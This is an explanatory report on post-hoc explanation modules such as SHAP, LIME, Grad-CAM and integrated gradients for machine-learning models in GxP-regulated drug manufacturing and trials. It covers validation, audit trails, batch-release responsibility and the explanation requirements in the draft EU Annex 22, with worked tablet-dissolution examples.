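# Explainable AI in pharmaceutical and other GxP-regulated settings: add-on explanation modules, their limits and what regulators expect

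## What is an explanation module, and why would a drug maker need one?

An explanation module is software that a company adds to a machine-learning model to give people some account of why the model produced a particular output. The module works from outside the model, usually after the output is produced, and plays no part in computing it. Drug makers are interested in these modules because their industry's rules make a particular person, department or company answerable for important decisions, while a modern machine-learning model often supplies only a score or a label.

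### The good-practice rules

The rules are known as GxP, short for "good practice", where the x stands for the activity they cover. The *Guidance on GxP data integrity* from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, lists five branches, and EUPATI's *Good Practice*, a web page for patients, gives the purpose of each. Good laboratory practice (GLP) is meant to make laboratory results reliable, especially in studies done before a drug is first tested in people. Good clinical practice (GCP) protects trial participants and the credibility of the results. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) aims to keep product quality consistent. Good distribution practice (GDP) keeps medicines unharmed and traceable on their way to the pharmacy, and good pharmacovigilance practice (GVP) covers safety monitoring once a medicine is on sale.

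Regulators enforce all this mainly by inspection. In the EU, national authorities carry out the inspections and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates them. According to EMA's *Inspections and compliance*, European authorities issued 2,436 GMP certificates and 17 statements of non-compliance in 2025. A site with a statement of non-compliance cannot sell its medicines in the EU.

The main European text on manufacturing software is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), under which manufacturers keep an up-to-date inventory of their relevant systems, a description of the data flows in the critical ones, and test reports whose acceptance criteria they can justify. Inspectors can also ask for information about software suppliers' quality systems, so a company that buys a model from a vendor needs access to the vendor's quality records. For clinical trials, EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline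 for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of the international GCP standard, similarly gives inspectors direct access to source records, including those at contractors' facilities. Under the guideline, inspectors should not routinely ask for the company's internal audit reports, so that auditors stay independent.

### Validation, change control and audit trails

Validation, in GxP, means documented evidence that a system does what its owner intends it to do. The EMA guideline on clinical trials applies this requirement from the system's design to its decommissioning, and bases the effort required on the harm the system could do to participants or to the reliability of the results. The user writes down what the system must do, tests whether it does it, and keeps a record of the results and any deviations. Under the MHRA's *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018),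 a simple pH meter may need only calibration, while a complex system needs validation for its intended purpose.

Engineers can test ordinary software and also read its code to find the rule that produced a result. A trained neural network's behaviour depends on many numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand, and engineers can learn very little by reading them. A company could show by testing that such a model catches 99 of every 100 cracked vials and still not know what in the image it responds to.

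Change control means that companies alter a validated system only under a defined procedure. Retraining a model on new data changes the model even if the software around it stays the same, and the GCP guideline expects companies to validate later changes according to their risk. An explanation of the old version may not hold for the retrained one.

Data integrity means that records stay complete, consistent and accurate for as long as the company keeps them. Inspectors use the acronym ALCOA for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The MHRA gives the example of the number 3.5, which is meaningless without the context that it is 3.5 mg of sodium chloride from batch 1234, recorded by J Smith on 1 July 2014. By the same reasoning, the record of a model's "reject" needs to include the input, the model version and the time. If a reviewer relied on an explanation, the explanation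 probably belongs in the record too. The MHRA also warns that validation reduces the risk to data but doesn't remove it, and that people can rely too heavily on a system's validated status.

An audit trail is a system-generated log of changes and deletions to important data. The Danish medicines inspector Alstrup (2024) compared electronic records without a validated audit trail to notes in pencil, which can be erased. An audit trail might show that version 3 of a model rejected vial 4,102 at 2:05 and that an operator then overruled it. It would not show why the model rejected the vial, which is what an explanation module is supposed to show.

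### Who answers for the decision

In EU manufacturing, an individual called the Qualified Person must certify every batch before the company can sell it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) allows the Qualified Person to delegate 21 listed checks and rely on the company's quality system, provided there is ongoing assurance that this reliance is "well founded". Under Annex 11, release software should let only a Qualified Person certify a batch, so a model may inform the decision but cannot make it.

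US regulations give the equivalent authority to a department. *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), requires a quality control unit to approve or reject every drug product, including products that a contractor made for the company. In clinical trials, responsibility rests with the sponsor, usually the drug company. The sponsor can transfer any of its tasks to a service provider, but under the EMA guideline it remains ultimately responsible for participants' safety and reliable data, so buying a model does not transfer that responsibility to the vendor.

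(EU medicines law is itself changing. According to HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek news report, the EU published new legislation on 3 December 2026 that will start to apply in December 2028.)

Annex 11 does not mention machine learning or explanations, so it gives no specific guidance on when a Qualified Person's reliance on an opaque model is "well founded". The law firm Arnold & Porter does not consider this omission a prohibition. Its webinar notice, *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), treats AI as one more manufacturing control that a company must justify and defend. The firm expects inspectors to ask, among other things, which decisions the model influences, who has the authority to change it, and how the company protects quality. This is lawyers' advice, not a regulator's position,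 though it fits the way the existing rules treat other software. More specific rules are being prepared. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI, which was still a draft on 4 November 2026.

### Core models, explanation modules and interpretable models

The core model is the trained machine-learning model whose output people use in the regulated task. Four uses are typical:

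- In visual inspection, a model classifies camera images of filled vials and flags cracks, stray particles or faulty seals.
- In process monitoring, a model predicts a quality attribute, such as how fast a tablet will dissolve, from temperatures, pressures and other production data.
- In toxicology, a model estimates from a compound's chemical structure whether it is likely to harm, say, the liver.
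- In safety monitoring, a model sorts incoming reports of adverse events so that staff read the most urgent ones first.

*A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing* (Sofianidis, Rožanec and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons a core model can be opaque. Its structure may be too complex for a person to follow, or its owner may keep its workings secret. Drug makers can face both problems when they buy a complex model from a vendor. A contract might require the vendor to disclose the model's workings, but it won't make them less complex.

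An explanation module is separate software that gives an account of the core model's outputs but plays no part in computing them. Most modules work post hoc, probing or approximating the core model after it has given its answer. They commonly produce SHAP values, LIME weights or heat maps, which mark some inputs, or some parts of an image, as more important than others. Annex 11 applies to all computerised systems used in GMP work, so a module that helps somebody decide about a batch seems to fall under the same rules as the model it explains.

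An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with five inputs, needs no explanation module because a person can read its calculation directly. Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, found no clear consensus on how "explainable" differs from "interpretable", and many authors use the terms interchangeably. The distinction that matters for a drug maker is whether people read the calculation itself or a second program's account of it, which can differ from the calculation.

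Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why the model rejected a particular vial, while a global explanation covers the whole model, such as which features of a vial image generally lead to rejection. Neither can replace the other, because a model may rely on sensible features across ten thousand batches and still do something strange with the next one, and even a good explanation of one batch gives a reviewer little information about the rest.

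### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a human expert.

Suppose a model predicts $D$, the percentage of a tablet's drug that will dissolve in 30 minutes. Its inputs are $M$, the moisture of the granules before pressing, and $P$, which is 1 if the batch ran on tablet press B and 0 if it ran on press A. After training, the model's formula is

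$$D = 85 - 10P + 0 \cdot M$$

A batch with moist granules comes off press B. The model predicts 75%, below the company's limit of 80%, and the reviewer asks why.

One explanation module attributes a ten-point drop in the prediction to high moisture. A formulation scientist would probably accept this, since moist granules can press into harder tablets, which dissolve more slowly. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful to the model, whose prediction stays at 75 whatever the moisture. A different module attributes the drop to press B. This explanation is faithful because it matches what the model computed, though the scientist may find it implausible because the two presses are supposed to be identical. It is also more useful, because it gives the company a reason to investigate whether the presses differ after all or the model has picked up an accidental pattern in its training data.

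In this toy case, anyone can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading the formula, but nobody can do that with a neural network. An expert can judge whether an explanation is plausible just by looking at it, whereas judging faithfulness requires some kind of test on the model, such as changing the moisture and seeing whether the prediction changes.

Researchers have often skipped that test. Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed 30 studies that applied explanation methods to medical models of voice and speech, and most of the studies relied mainly on a qualitative reading of the explanations. Such a reading by an expert mostly checks whether an explanation is plausible. None of the studies tested the explanations with clinicians or other intended users. Ebraheem and colleagues also cite a review of explainable AI in cardiology in which 47% of the studies did not formally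 evaluate their explanations. These are clinical models, and the search for the 30 studies ended in February 2025, so the figures describe practice in a neighbouring field and not the current state of drug manufacturing.

### Three jobs for an explanation

A drug maker may want an explanation for three different purposes, and the rest of this report assesses explanation modules against each. Ebraheem and colleagues describe similar aims in medicine: evaluating a model, justifying its individual predictions, and finding its errors.

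One job comes at approval, before the model goes into use, when the company wants to show its own quality staff, and later an inspector, that the model relies on sensible features. This calls mainly for a global explanation, and its readers have time, test data and usually a data scientist present. In the tablet example, a faithful global explanation would have exposed the model's dependence on the press, but reviewers would have accepted the moisture explanation.

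Another job is to help a reviewer decide whether to accept or overrule a single output during routine work. The explanation is local, and the reviewer may have only moments to read it. It must not only be faithful to the model but also help the reviewer catch more of the model's wrong outputs without rejecting the right ones. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could easily be worse than none, because it gives the reviewer a reason to approve a mistake.

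The module's remaining job is to help investigate failures. Under the eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, a US manufacturer must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy or failed batch, even if the batch has already shipped, and must extend the investigation to other batches that may share the problem. In Europe, Annex 11 calls for companies to identify the root cause of any critical incident with a computerised system. If a model passed a batch that it should have flagged, investigators will want to know why, perhaps months later. They can only investigate this properly if the company kept the exact model version, the inputs and the module's settings. An unfaithful explanation is especially damaging here because the company bases its corrective action on it. In the tablet example, the company would tighten its moisture controls, close the investigation and keep using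 a model that responds only to the press.

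## How do explanation modules produce their accounts?

Most explanation modules change some of the inputs, run the core model again and record how the output changes. SHAP, LIME, most counterfactual searches and surrogate models can all work this way, so a company can use them on a vendor's product without seeing inside it, as long as it can run the product many times. Heat maps such as Grad-CAM, and the related method of integrated gradients, instead use a network's gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes when an input, or some value inside the network, changes slightly. Computing gradients requires access to the network itself, which a vendor may not give.

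### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP takes the difference between the prediction for the case under review and the prediction for a reference case, then divides that difference among the inputs.

Another example is a tablet-dissolution model with three inputs: compression force (F), granule moisture (M) and particle size (P, which stood for the tablet press in the earlier example). The model predicts 85% dissolution for a normal reference batch and 70% for a new batch with high compression force, moist granules and coarse particles. The reviewer wants to know how much each input contributed to the 15-point drop.

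The module makes up hybrid batches that take some inputs from the new batch and the rest from the reference batch. Write $v(S)$ for the model's prediction when the inputs in the set $S$ come from the new batch. Three inputs give eight combinations:

| Inputs taken from the new batch | Predicted % dissolved |
|---|---|
| none | 85 |
| F | 80 |
| M | 84 |
| P | 83 |
| F, M | 76 |
| F, P | 77 |
| M, P | 82 |
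| F, M, P | 70 |

Now walk from the reference batch to the new batch, switching one input at a time. If force goes first, then moisture, then particle size, the prediction falls from 85 to 80, 76 and 70, so force accounts for 5 points of the drop. If force goes last, the prediction falls from 85 to 83, 82 and 70, and force accounts for 12. High compression does more damage in this model when the granules are already moist and coarse. There is no good reason to prefer one order, so SHAP averages over all of them:

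| Order of switching | F | M | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, M, P | −5 | −4 | −6 |
| F, P, M | −5 | −7 | −3 |
| M, F, P | −8 | −1 | −6 |
| M, P, F | −12 | −1 | −2 |
| P, F, M | −6 | −7 | −2 |
| P, M, F | −12 | −1 | −2 |
| **Average** | **−8** | **−3.5** | **−3.5** |

The three averages sum to −15, which is the whole gap. They are Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The usual formula gives the same numbers without listing every order:

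$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. The bracket is the change in the prediction when input $i$ joins the inputs already switched, and the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. For compression force this gives

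$$\phi_F = \tfrac{1}{3}(-5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-6) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-12) = -8$$

The reviewer usually sees a bar chart that starts at 85, ends at 70 and has one bar per input. The bar for force does not show that force's effect ranged from −5 to −12 depending on the other two inputs.

Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values with a uniqueness proof. They showed that, among explanations that are a sum of one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers add up to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof takes $v$, the function that gives the model's output for each subset of inputs, as given, so somebody still has to decide what value a "missing" input should have.

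Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe the main options. The simplest is a single reference case, as in the tablet example. More often the module averages the model's predictions over values drawn from a background dataset, perhaps a few hundred past batches. It can draw those values without regard to the inputs that stay fixed (the marginal version) or only from cases where those inputs have similar values (the conditional version). Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, because conditional distributions are hard to estimate.

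The two versions can differ on whether an input matters at all. Chen and colleagues point out that the conditional version spreads credit among correlated inputs even if the model does not use all of them. In the earlier press example, the model ignored moisture completely, but the conditional version could still have assigned moisture part of the blame if moist granules usually went to press B.

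Mehdiyev and Fettke (2020), in *Local Post-Hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing*, give an early example from a factory that makes tools and fixtures rather than medicines. They trained a neural network to predict whether a part would pass inspection from inputs such as the number of process steps, energy use and planned setup time. Real production data were scarce, so they used partly artificial data. The explanations were meant for process experts with little knowledge of machine learning, who would see Shapley values and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot for each prediction. To draw an ICE plot, the software varies one input across its range, holds the others at their actual values and plots the prediction. The plot needs only one model run per point on the curve and, unlike a single Shapley value, shows how the prediction would respond to a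 larger or smaller change in that input.

### Why exact Shapley values are expensive

Each extra input doubles the number of hybrids. Three inputs need 8, ten need 1,024, twenty need about a million and thirty need about a billion. If the core model takes a millisecond per run, an exact explanation takes about 17 minutes with twenty inputs and 12 days with thirty. Averaging over 100 background batches would multiply both times by 100. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the practical limit at about twenty inputs.

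Most modules therefore take a sample. Permutation SHAP averages over a random selection of switching orders. With thirty inputs, 100 random orders take roughly 3,000 model runs. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies the method to the difference between two runs of a financial forecasting system, and notes that the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated sampling, though any single estimate will be off. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

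Sampling orders in pairs, each followed by its reverse, improves the estimate with little extra computation. In the tablet example, force gets −5 from the order F, M, P and −12 from the reverse, and their average of −8.5 is much closer to the exact −8 than either. Programmers used this method for years without fully understanding why it works so well. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proved that the Shapley value depends on only one of two components of $v$, and that pairing removes the other from the calculation. The paper used this result to build a new estimator, OddSHAP, which was the most accurate in its benchmark when more model runs were allowed.

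Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, samples hybrids instead of orders. It fits a linear formula to the model's predictions on them, giving each hybrid the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With ten inputs, a hybrid that takes one input from the new case has 70 times the weight of one that takes five. The formula's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if it is fitted to every possible hybrid with these weights, and approximate them if it is fitted to a sample.

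*Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) compared two approximation methods, Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, with exact values in a system that makes a forecast and then chooses a plan. Computing the exact values for its eight groups of inputs required 256 combinations. Each method ran at five smaller evaluation budgets, with 50 random seeds per budget. Permutation SHAP was very good at recovering the ranking of the inputs. However, eight groups is a small problem, and a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that the sizes of the contributions are correct.

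SHAP values are faster to compute for some types of model. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. For models made of many decision trees, which are common for tables of process data, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the trees' structure to compute exact values. Its running time grows with $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree and $D$ their depth. An ensemble of 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5 needs on the order of 400,000 elementary steps, regardless of the number of inputs. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through a neural network layer by layer, which is fast but gives only approximate values for most networks.

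### LIME

LIME replaces the core model with a simple formula that is meant to hold only near the case under review. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the core model, $x$ is the case and $G$ is a family of simple models, usually linear ones. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$'s outputs, with cases close to $x$ counting more. The penalty $\Omega$ grows with the complexity of $g$. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of inputs in the formula at some number $K$. The procedure has four steps:

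1. Perturb: make many altered copies of the case by switching parts of it off at random. For text, a part is a word. For images, it is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, which LIME greys out.
2. Query: run the core model on every copy.
3. Weight: give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast it shrinks.
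4. Fit: choose the $K$ most useful parts and fit a weighted linear regression to the core model's outputs.

The reviewer sees the regression's coefficients, typically as bars coloured by whether they count for or against the prediction. For an image, the display keeps the patches with the largest positive coefficients and greys out the rest.

The eight tablet hybrids show what the kernel width does. LIME would normally sample at random, but with only three inputs it is easy to use all eight. Suppose that each input set back to its reference value cuts a hybrid's weight by a fixed fraction. A linear fit then gives these coefficients:

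| Weight lost per input set back | F | M | P | Fitted value for the new batch (core model: 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (very wide kernel) | −7.75 | −3.25 | −3.25 | 72.5 |
| one half | −9.0 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 71.2 |
| nine tenths (narrow kernel) | −11.1 | −6.2 | −5.4 | 70.1 |

Every row is a correct calculation. The narrow kernel matches the core model closely at the new batch, but its formula predicts about 93% for the reference batch, where the core model predicts 85%. The wide kernel's formula is a compromise across all eight hybrids and misses the core model's prediction for the new batch by 2.5 points. Force is the most important input in every row, although its coefficient varies by more than three points. None of the rows equals the SHAP values, because LIME sets its weights by a rule of thumb, while Kernel SHAP runs the same kind of regression with the weights that produce Shapley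 values.

LIME's running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the core model. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree model, but about 10 minutes for an image network. These timings are from 2016, but the ratio between them still matters on an inspection line that handles several vials a second. There, a method that needs thousands of runs per image is more practical for investigating a few disputed rejects than for explaining all of them.

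Switching patches off also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no set of patches can explain the label. A vial inspection model that responds to the overall tint of the glass would have the same problem. LIME can at least measure how well its formula fits the copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that measurement.

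### Gradient heat maps and Grad-CAM

The simplest gradient method for images computes, for each pixel, how much the score for "cracked" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The size of that change sets the pixel's brightness on the heat map. The method needs one forward pass through the network to get the score and one backward pass to get the gradients, which together take about as much computation as running the model two or three times. The maps tend to be speckled. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and needs correspondingly more computation.

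Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works at a coarser level. An image network processes a picture in layers, and each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids recording how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM usually takes the last such layer. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $y$ is the score for the class of interest and $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid, it computes

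$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect of map $k$ on the score. The heat map $L$ is the weighted sum of all the maps, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose one feature map responds to thin dark lines and has a weight of 0.8 for "cracked", while another responds to reflections and has a weight of −0.3. Where the maps have values of 2 and 1, the heat map shows 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. Where they have values of 0 and 3, the sum is −0.9 and the heat map shows nothing. A reviewer therefore can't see where the evidence counts against a crack. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because the maps otherwise tended to highlight objects of other classes.

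The software enlarges the grid and overlays it on the image in colour. The last convolutional layer in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a 16-pixel square of a 224 by 224 pixel image. This may be enough to show that the model responded to the neck of a vial and not its base, but it is hardly enough to outline a hairline crack. An earlier layer may have a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were much worse at distinguishing one class from another. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it is fast enough to run on every image.

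### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures only how a model's output responds to very small changes in the input, so it can be close to zero even when the input matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which has the shape of a simple dissolution curve. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.993 at $x = 1$, where it has levelled off. The gradient there is only 0.034, so a plain gradient map would mark the input as almost irrelevant.

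Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up gradients along the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the dissolution-shaped example this gives 0.993, the full change. As with SHAP, the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference in outputs and using more points if they don't.

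In an example from drug discovery, they applied the method to networks that predict from a molecule's structure whether it will be active against a biological target, and displayed the results as a heat map over the molecule's atoms and pairs of atoms. For one molecule, bonded pairs contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs together −3%. In another network, they noticed that several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically. The explanation exposed a real flaw in the model, but recognising it took specialists who knew what the attributions should have looked like.

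Integrated gradients and SHAP can attribute the same change in a model's output differently. Consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, just as a packing line runs at the speed of its slower machine. If the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to the input with the value 1, the bottleneck. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients would probably suit an investigator looking for the machine to fix, while Shapley values would suit one asking which changes were necessary.

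### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. The tablet table contains an example, assuming again that the company's limit is 80%. If the compression force is returned to its reference value and the other two inputs stay the same, the model predicts 82% and the batch passes. Correcting only the moisture gives 77%, and correcting only the particle size gives 76%, so the batch would still fail. The reviewer would read a single sentence saying that the model would have predicted 82% if the compression force had been normal.

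With continuous inputs, software has to search for such a change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets the search up as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is the distance between the original case $x$ and the altered case $x'$. The software keeps the core model fixed and adjusts $x'$, raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. It repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the best result, or offers several of them as alternatives. The search is faster if gradients are available.

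The distance measure determines which changes count as small. The paper recommends adding up the changes in all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies in the data, which tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few inputs. In its example of a network that predicts law students' grades, a plain squared distance gave one student with a previous grade average of 2.7 a counterfactual average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. When the distance accounted for each input's spread, the counterfactual had an average of 2.9 and a much better entrance exam score. The search also returned fractional values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1, until the programmers restricted it to those two values. A drug maker would similarly need to rule out compression forces that its presses cannot produce.

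Later work has focused on such restrictions. DiCE, which Sofianidis and colleagues cover in their manufacturing review, returns several different counterfactuals at once and lets the user constrain them. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares methods partly on how they keep their suggestions plausible and whether they accept rules from experts.

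A counterfactual can leave out inputs that the model used. The tablet counterfactual includes only force, but moisture and particle size together account for seven of the 15 lost points.

### Global surrogate models

The methods so far explain one output at a time. A global surrogate is a second, simpler model that approximates the core model across all its inputs. To build one, a data scientist runs the core model on a large set of cases and trains a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, on the outputs. Because the tree is trained on these outputs rather than measured dissolution, it also learns the core model's mistakes. Sofianidis and colleagues describe an early version, TREPAN, which queries a neural network and grows a tree from the outputs.

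A tree fitted to the eight tablet hybrids would split first on compression force and then, for high-force batches only, on moisture:

- If force is normal, predict 83.5%.
- If force is high and moisture is normal, predict 78.5%.
- If force and moisture are both high, predict 73%.

This tree captures about 85% of the variation in the core model's predictions, and a reviewer can learn it in a minute. For the new batch, it predicts 73%, while the core model predicted 70%. Particle size doesn't appear in the tree, although the SHAP values for particle size and moisture were equal. A deeper tree would include particle size and match the core model more closely, but a tree deep enough to copy a complex model exactly might be no easier to read than the model itself.

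Building the tree requires one run of the core model for every case in the training set. After that, the tree takes very little computation to use until the core model changes.

### What the user has to choose

None of these methods runs without settings. Software packages come with defaults, so a company may make the following choices without noticing:

| Choice | Where it applies | What it controls |
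|---|---|---|
| Background data or baseline | SHAP, integrated gradients | What the case is compared with, and so the size of the gap and how it divides |
| Treatment of missing inputs | SHAP, LIME | Whether the altered cases are realistic, and whether correlated inputs share credit |
| Kernel width | LIME | How large a neighbourhood the simple formula has to fit |
| Number of samples or steps | Sampled SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Numerical error and running time |
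| Random seed | Any method that samples or starts at random | Which samples or starting points the software draws, and whether a second run gives the same answer |
| Layer | Grad-CAM | How fine the map is and how well it separates classes |
| Size of the parts | LIME and SHAP on images or text | Whether credit goes to pixels, patches, words or whole groups |
| Distance measure and allowed ranges | Counterfactuals | Which changes count as small, and which are possible |
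| Size of the simple model | LIME, surrogates | How much the reviewer has to read, and how much it leaves out |

A company can reduce the effect of the random seed by drawing more samples, because with enough of them every seed gives nearly the same result. It still has to choose the baseline, the kernel width and the layer, however much computing it uses, because these settings define what the module measures.

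The choice of baseline can greatly affect the explanation. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model in which gender is one of the inputs and the baseline is all zeros. If male is coded as 0, being male receives an attribution of 0. If it is coded as 1, the attribution is −10, although the two models make identical predictions. The same problem could arise for a company that codes its tablet presses as 0 and 1. In vial inspection, integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline gives every purely black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. A black particle would therefore not show up in the explanation even if it caused the rejection. Sarpong and Commey recommend using a blurred or average image as the baseline instead.

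They also propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports attributions. It includes most of the settings above and the exact output being explained, which is easy to overlook. Many classifiers compute a raw score and then convert it into a probability, and software may explain either one. An attribution of 0.4 on the raw score does not mean the probability rose by 40 percentage points. Settings also need to be under change control, because a software update that alters the default background data can change the explanation for the same model and the same batch.

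## What does the draft EU annex on AI in manufacturing ask of explanations?

European medicines inspectors name SHAP, LIME and heat maps in section 8 of PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, a six-page supplement on AI to the European manufacturing rules. Under the section's two short clauses, a company would record which features drove a model's decisions during testing, and someone would review those features before approving the test results. The drafters set no test of whether the model actually used the recorded features, and they wrote nothing about explaining each output once the model is in routine use.

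The annex grew out of the revision of Annex 11, on computerised systems. EMA's working group of GMP inspectors was revising Annex 11 in 2025 when it decided to give AI a separate annex, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The group wrote it with PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, whose members include inspectorates well beyond the EU. The consultant Drapeau (2026) reports in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the FDA and the MHRA sat in as observers. The European Commission put the draft out for comment from 7 July to 7 October 2025, together with revisions of Annex 11 and of the GMP chapter on documentation, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*.

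Annex 22 would add to Annex 11 without replacing it. Scilife, a quality software vendor, notes that the 2011 version of Annex 11 applies on its own for now.

### Which models the draft covers

The draft applies to models that learned from data and are used in critical GMP applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must be static, so they don't keep learning during use, and deterministic, so identical inputs always give identical outputs. A vial classifier that reports a 93% chance of a crack still counts as deterministic if the same image gives 93% every time.

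Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. They may use them in other applications if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

These limits concern core models, and the drafters did not say how they apply to explanation modules. LIME and sampled SHAP can give slightly different numbers from one run to the next, and a core model that behaved like this would fall outside the annex's scope. A company can make the explanation repeatable by fixing and recording the random seed, but this does not make it more accurate. A module that used a language model to turn SHAP values into a paragraph for the reviewer would be harder to defend, at least for critical decisions.

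### What section 8 requires

Under clause 8.1, systems should capture and record, during testing, the features "that have contributed to a particular classification or decision", such as a rejection. Companies should also highlight the key factors "where applicable", using feature attribution, such as SHAP or LIME, or visual tools, such as heat maps. Clause 8.2 makes a review of the features part of approving the test results, to ensure that the model bases its decisions on "relevant and appropriate features". The effort depends on the risk.

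For vial inspection, this might mean saving a heat map for each of 2,000 test images along with the model's decision. A reviewer would check the heat maps for all the wrong decisions and a sample of the right ones to see whether they mark the crack rather than the label or the background. The results would go into the test documentation, which the company has to keep under clause 7.4.

A data scientist could do all this once, offline, before the model goes live, so the company would not need an explanation module on the production line. Clause 8.1 covers only the testing period, although the word "systems" might suggest that the inspection system itself has to capture the features.

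The drafters evidently expect companies to use some opaque models, since SHAP and LIME exist mainly to explain models that people can't read. The phrase "where applicable" probably also leaves room for interpretable models, which don't need these methods. Digital Journal reports that the draft treats AI "black boxes" as unacceptable in GMP environments, but the phrase "black box" appears only once in the PIC/S text, in the glossary's neutral definition of LIME.

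### Why a plausible explanation could pass

Clause 8.1 assumes that a company can find out which features contributed to a decision. Under a strict reading, an unfaithful explanation fails the clause because it records features that did not contribute. However, the clause gives no method for checking whether an explanation is faithful, and an inspector can't check this from the saved explanations alone.

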